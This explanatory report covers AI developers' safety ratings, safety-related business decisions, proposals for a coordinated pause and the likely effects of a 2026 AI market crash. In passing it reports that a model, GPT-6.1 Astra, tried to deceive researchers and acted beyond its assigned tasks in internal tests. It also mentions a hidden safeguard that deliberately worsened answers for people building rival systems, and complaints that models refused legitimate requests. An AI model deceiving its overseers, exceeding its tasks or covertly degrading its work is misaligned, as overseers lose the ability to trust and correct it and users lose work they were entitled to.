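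Outside ratings are easier to compare. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, asks a panel of experts to grade developers on a scale where 4 is an A and 2 is a C.

| | Summer 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) |

Google's advertising profits could pay for all the safety work it wanted to do, yet it scored lower than two developers that depended on investors. This is evidence against a simple rule that richer developers are safer, though four companies are too few to rule out a weaker link between wealth and safety. The panel also grades mostly what companies publish, so a developer that tested thoroughly but published nothing about it would score badly.

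SaferAI, which rates how companies manage risk, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 after the October 2024 policy change, and to 1.7 a year later, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. The Future of Life Institute's score for Anthropic hardly moved in the second half of 2025, so the two groups evidently look for different things. Anthropic's valuation rose by hundreds of billions of dollars after SaferAI lowered its scores, and there is no sign that investors cared about the ratings.

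### Decisions that cost money

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests.

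OpenAI could easily afford to cancel GPT-6.1. Its revenue was about $1 billion a week. If GPT-6.1 would have raised that by 10% for the roughly six weeks until its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November, the cancellation cost about $600 million, less than 0.5% of OpenAI's cash. Customers also already had GPT-6 Astra, released earlier in September, and two related models released a week before the cancellation. The cost may have been higher, because OpenAI's revenue stopped growing that autumn, but the poor reception of GPT-6.2 may explain that.

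Customer demand explains the decision at least as well as abundant capital does. GPT-6.1's main attraction was supposed to be its ability to handle tasks without human help, and few businesses would leave a model unsupervised if it deceived people and exceeded its instructions. Reputation also mattered because OpenAI was preparing to list its shares. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but that endangered other people.

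OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra came closer to such a test. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that the company judged the model to have reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, so at first it gave only trusted testers access to the most powerful features. OpenAI also warned that safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Some customers would presumably have paid for the restricted features, so fear of regulation and of being blamed for an attack explains the restrictions better than demand does.

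In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI wrote that stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases. The cancelled model makes that believable. But the company still launched two flagship models within about eleven weeks, and outsiders don't know how quickly it would have released models without those requirements. A developer whose sales have stalled also has a reason to attribute delays to caution.

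Anthropic's refusal to give the military unrestricted use of its models had a clearer financial cost. The company lost its $200 million contract and told a court that billions of dollars in revenue were at risk. The contract was worth less than 1 percent of the money Anthropic raised that month, so capital made the refusal easier. But capital can't have been the motive, because agreeing would have cost the company less. The government was also pressing Anthropic to agree, so principle and reputation are the most likely explanations.

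*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* describes the publicity as good for business, since many companies want a supplier they can trust. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion by late May, though the main reason is probably its rapid sales growth. The essay distinguishes a public refusal, which customers can notice and reward, from restraint in training a model, which they never see. Its example is Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June. A paragraph in the 319-page document accompanying the model disclosed a hidden safeguard that would worsen the model's answers if it judged that someone was using the model to develop a rival's frontier system. People could object only because Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard. Researchers found the paragraph within hours, and about a day later Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible.

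Customers can also push against safety measures. In September 2026 Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models after customers complained that the old ones refused too many legitimate requests. According to Axios, safeguards would intervene 85 percent less often on medical and biological questions, and about 60 percent less often per session for some cybersecurity users. This didn't necessarily make the models more dangerous. If 90 of every 100 interventions had been false alarms, a better filter could remove 85 of them and still catch every harmful request. The published percentages don't include how many harmful requests got through before and after the change, so they aren't enough to tell whether the models became more dangerous.

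A government order, unrelated to Anthropic's finances, caused the longest known interruption to its models in 2026. On June 12, three days after the release of Fable 5, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable or Mythos. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly, so it suspended both models worldwide. The episode shows that a government can stop a rich developer within hours, but *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that it was a poor substitute for a planned pause, because it came after the release and followed no rule the company had known in advance.

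### Slowing down together

Three days after submitting its draft prospectus in June 2026, Anthropic published a report on AI systems that help build their successors. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reported the company's view that the world would be better off being able to slow or temporarily stop frontier development. Anthropic cautioned that if one developer slowed down while less careful ones carried on, it could backfire. According to TechTrenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Anthropic would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same. Fudan University describes plans to bring together governments, scientists, civil society groups and competitors to work out how such a pause could happen.

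Anthropic gives up little until others accept the proposal, so making it is weak evidence that the company is willing to give up profit. The proposal may still be sincere, because a company that feared both its rivals' carelessness and falling behind them would propose the same thing.

Competition law complicates any such agreement. On September 18, 2026, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow exemption so that developers could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work need not wait for an exemption.

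Courts have good reason to be suspicious of competitors who agree to do less. In the earlier example of four firms in a growing market, a joint plan to spend less raised their combined profit from $44 billion to $100 billion. Developers could therefore want a slowdown for safety, profit or both, and an agreement would look much the same in each case. But American law requires proof of an agreement, and publicly supporting the same policy is not enough. The companies' behaviour doesn't suggest an agreement either, since OpenAI launched three models that month.

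The suit may still discourage the private talks that developers would need to settle what to pause and how to check it. In *AI & Antitrust*, a collection of expert opinions from November 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most specialists who replied opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance could, for example, make clear that developers may share test results or agree on inspection methods, without allowing them to agree on release dates.

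On September 29, the day after OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1, AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose their auditors before those standards are set.

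Political pressure explains the accord better than abundant capital, because audits are cheap compared with a data centre and the companies could have hired auditors at any time. All six agreed to the same steps, so complying puts none of them at a disadvantage to the others. The accord doesn't require anyone to delay a model, but auditors with access to training plans could provide the verification that Anthropic has made a condition of pausing.

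## Forecasts of what a crash would change

Until the autumn of 2026, writers could only imagine an AI bust. Forecasts of its effects are informed arguments, not measurements, and two months of falling prices can test only parts of them. Some of their assumptions have already proved wrong.

### How far progress would slow

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI risk, argued in 2024 that a crash in AI shares would slow progress modestly, because developers with little revenue would struggle to raise money. One reader thought the slowdown could be severe. AI has advanced partly because investment and the number of researchers have grown exponentially, and a bust would probably interrupt that growth.

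Todd replied that shares could crash without a large fall in investment, since the biggest cloud companies have steady income from other businesses. Past investment had also "baked in" much of the growth in computing power, so cuts might take a couple of years to affect it. This persuaded the reader, but Todd admitted that the point about steady income had weakened since 2024, because companies were borrowing more and spending more relative to their revenue.

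Past orders would also protect a developer only temporarily. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power, has ordered 60 more for each of the next two years, and loses a quarter of its equipment to wear each year. If it orders nothing else, its computing power still rises to 161 units after two years, but it falls to 121 in the third year and 91 in the fourth.

The argument also depends on companies being able to pay for what they have ordered. In *Bubble Politics*, written after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Leicht judged that funding for the next few years of construction was mostly committed. But companies can promise to buy computing power without having the money to pay for it, as OpenAI's commitments show.

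So far, forecasters have lowered their spending expectations for later years more than for the near future. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported at the end of October that five technology companies would spend up to $828 billion in 2026. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that, after the elections, the analyst Dan Ives still expected more than $1 trillion in 2027, but now thought spending growth would peak that year instead of in 2028 or 2029. This fits Todd's delay, but it is one analyst's opinion, and a two-year delay would have few visible effects after two months.

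A comment under *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, an essay from late 2025, estimated the size of the slowdown. The commenter expected the computing power behind the leading models to grow 200- to 400-fold by 2031, and thought a bust might reduce that by up to a factor of three. Growth would still be at least 67-fold, and the loss would equal little more than a year of progress at the pace expected without a bust. The commenter also thought revenue of $40 billion to $80 billion a year could pay for the computing power one leading developer would need by 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI had both reached that range by late 2026.

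### Why shares can fall while AI advances

Leicht also argues that investment follows AI progress only loosely. Investors can only buy shares in particular businesses, such as chip makers, data centres and developers, and any of these could do badly even if AI transforms the world.

These investments can't all succeed. If a few countries host data centres for the whole world, the national data centres that other governments want will lack customers. If the developers of large models keep most of the revenue, companies that build applications on those models will earn little. As it becomes clear which investors were wrong, some shares will fall even if AI improves as quickly as hoped.

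The sell-off gives this some support. Deutscher (2026), in *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*, reported that infrastructure stocks fell on November 25 while Anthropic rose. OpenAI's missed targets later hurt its suppliers far more than they hurt Anthropic. An index that averages these companies is therefore a poor guide to whether AI itself is slowing down.

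*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* draws a much stronger conclusion from a bust, that language models are not a quick route to AGI and alignment researchers have more time. It argues that if they were a quick route, there would be no bubble. But the essay also accepts that AI could transform the economy while its developers fail to profit, because cheap open models limit what they can charge. Developers could go bankrupt for the same reason while their models were approaching AGI, so safety researchers would be mistaken to relax because share prices had fallen. The essay's account of slow progress outside coding is also out of date.

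### An opening for regulation

*We're not prepared for an AI market crash* (Remmelt, 2025) argues that a crash would be the best time to restrict AI companies, because executives would be distracted and short of money, and the press and public would turn against them. Writing in April 2025, Remmelt expected the bubble to burst by 2027 and took OpenAI's $300 billion valuation as a sign that it was already at a late stage. That valuation has since more than quadrupled, so it was a worse warning sign than the debts of the data-centre company CoreWeave, which Remmelt also cited.

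In 2026 AI companies lost a political fight while they were still rich, which counts against the argument's assumption that they win such fights because of their wealth. A week before voters backed limits on data centres, the Nasdaq was only about 6 percent below its record, and the big falls came after the vote. Ives estimated that at least 10 percent of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres planned in the United States would never be built. Oreskovic quotes Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, as saying that every large cloud company was now considering building abroad.

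A bust might not reduce lobbying much either, because lobbying is cheap. A $100 million campaign would equal about $1 of every $8,000 in the $828 billion that the five companies planned to spend. A company at risk of failing also has more reason to lobby than a financially secure one.

The voters' concerns were mostly about land, electricity and water. Limits on data centres could slow AI by making computing power scarcer, but they don't require anyone to test a model. Campaigners who want safety rules would still have to persuade this movement to adopt their cause.

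The US government might also rescue the companies. Karthik Tadepalli made this objection to Remmelt in 2025, arguing that competition with China would lead it to do so. Remmelt disagreed but was open to changing the forecast if support reached the scale of the CHIPS Act, a $280 billion American law that subsidises chip making. The idea has gained backers since then. 虎嗅网's *哈佛大学教授：美国正在豪赌AI，但要是赌输了怎么办？* (2026), a Chinese summary of an essay by the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, lists President Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman among those who want the government to own large stakes in AI companies. A government could attach safety conditions to a rescue, but as a shareholder it would lose money whenever those conditions delayed a profitable model.

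### The credibility of people who warned

Many AI experts earned policymakers' trust by correctly predicting that AI would advance faster than most people expected. Leicht fears that a bust would look like proof they were wrong. Support for rules to reduce catastrophic risks would fall most, because those risks seem serious only to people who expect rapid progress. Remmelt likewise expected that anyone who talked about powerful AI during a slump would be ridiculed.

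These forecasts assume that the public judges AI's capabilities by share prices, but there is little sign of that so far. Ted Parkhill, an investment manager who told Reuters on November 5 that not every AI share deserved its price, also said there was "no question" that AI would transform the world. The sell-off had more to do with who would pay for AI and where companies could build than with whether AI worked.

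People who warned about AI came under attack in 2026, largely because others had taken them seriously. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拿出3208亿，这是为AI灭世论“买单”吗？* (2026), the investor Gavin Baker accused Dario Amodei in August of feeding public hostility to AI and data centres. Amodei replied that the hostility came from a wider loss of trust. On October 14 Mark Levine, who oversees New York City's pension funds, cited warnings from Anthropic and its staff when he asked the company to pause its share sale. Both episodes came before the worst of the sell-off, so they can't show how people would react to years of losses and bankruptcies.

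Leicht advises experts who relied on booming investment to make their case to keep quiet for a while after a bust, because defending old predictions would only remind policymakers of them. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* recommends drawing attention to harm AI already does, such as chatbots manipulating vulnerable people. The second approach seems more robust, since such harm would still be real after share prices fell.

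### Safety groups that depend on AI wealth

A bust could also leave safety groups short of money. Todd warned in 2024 that many of their donors owned shares in AI companies, and that a crash would probably come when other investments were falling too. Donors might lose half their capital.

This dependence has grown. In October 2026 Anthropic pledged 5 percent of its shares to a new public benefit fund, in addition to the founders' own pledges. About half of Anthropic's employees also take part in its donation-matching programme, according to Olson (2026) in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*. The 5 percent was worth roughly $70 billion at its low point in November and $110 billion ten days later. But little of it may go to safety groups, because Anthropic plans to keep much of its safety research in-house and has suggested using the fund to deal with AI's effects on jobs.

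Bass (2026), a hostile critic of Anthropic, claims that Good Ventures, a foundation that supports many safety groups, holds more than $7 billion of the company's shares. If so, the foundation would lose over $3.5 billion if the share price halved. Bass concludes that groups with such funding can't judge Anthropic independently. Evaluators have good reason to disclose what their funders own, although a financial interest doesn't prove that anyone's judgement is biased.

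Anthropic's shares recovered too quickly for the autumn sell-off to test this forecast properly. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* (November 22) describes nonprofits preparing to expand. Groups that hire staff before the donations arrive would be the most exposed to a later crash. Some donors have begun to protect themselves. Wealth advisers report in The News International's *AI bubble fears hit OpenAI, Anthropic employees* (2026) that staff at the leading developers were moving money into other investments as early as August.

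Some donors keep AI shares so that they will have the most to give if AI advances fastest and the danger is greatest. But if, as Leicht argues, shares can crash while AI keeps improving, these donors could lose the money just when safety groups need it.

### Would a crash help China?

Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (December 2025) predicted that a bust would push American companies towards expensive products and military contracts. Cheap Chinese models would then become standard in much of the world. The forecast assumed that language models were reaching a plateau and that a mixture of state and private funding would protect China.

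The first assumption was wrong, since models continued to improve rapidly in 2026. The second did not hold for share prices, because the STAR 50, an index of Chinese technology companies, crashed before American shares did and fell much further.

| | STAR 50 | American technology shares |
|---|---|---|
| Fall from peak by October 27, 2026 | 40% | 6% (Nasdaq) |
| Fall from peak by November 21, 2026 | 44% | 18% (Nasdaq) |
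| Price relative to past earnings, late October | about 100 | 30 (Nasdaq 100) |

AsiaOne's *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026) found no obvious trigger for the crash, although traders mentioned high prices, tax bills and the threat of foreign bans on Chinese equipment. The crash will probably make it harder for Chinese technology companies to sell new shares. *The AI bust is a growing threat to China's economy* (Ma, 2026) reported that regulators were discouraging new listings to support prices, which closes off one source of money for developers.

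China's AI spending may still be better protected than its share prices. In *The AI Financial Fault Line*, Cytera (2026) argues that state banks and funds can keep paying for projects that private investors would abandon, though they will also waste more money. Chinese developers' spending over the next year or two will be a better test of this than the STAR 50. Cytera doesn't think a Western crash would automatically make China the winner, because China still lacks access to the most advanced chips.

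Chinese companies may gain customers even without an American crash. According to Allison, they invest about a tenth as much as the largest American cloud companies, yet their models already handle nearly two-thirds of the text that AI processes worldwide. Allison also warns that a failed American bet on AI would disrupt defence plans and damage confidence in American power.

Chatham House expected that the United States might respond to a bust with new export controls. New controls on indirect chip shipments and on China's use of computers abroad came in November 2026, but Ma attributes them to a spying scandal involving Nvidia, not to falling share prices. Because rivalry between the two countries can evidently get worse without a bust, it is hard to say how much a bust would add.

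The prediction that a crash would push AI developers toward military work has not really been tested either, because the leading American developers have still had plenty of cash. Such a shift would matter for safety because a developer that needs government money can't easily refuse the government's terms. Anthropic was raising money easily when it turned down the Pentagon's demands, and a company that had just failed to raise money might have agreed to them.

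### Fewer and richer survivors

The commenter who estimated the slowdown also expected survivors such as Google to get their "pick of the wreckage", including researchers and almost-finished data centres. This assumes that some companies still have cash when others fail. Events in the autumn have been consistent with that assumption so far, as Alphabet and Anthropic kept their access to money while smaller data-centre companies lost much of theirs. But no frontier developer has failed, so the forecast is untested. If voters do block new construction, sites that already have permission will become more valuable, and the richest companies will be best placed to buy them.

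In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model of the AI race, having fewer developers lowers the risk of a catastrophe. A government rescue could prevent that reduction in risk by keeping a failing developer in the race. Consolidation after a crash would leave regulators with fewer companies to inspect, but it would undermine Remmelt's hope that the industry would be too weak to resist regulation, because each remaining company would have more money and influence.
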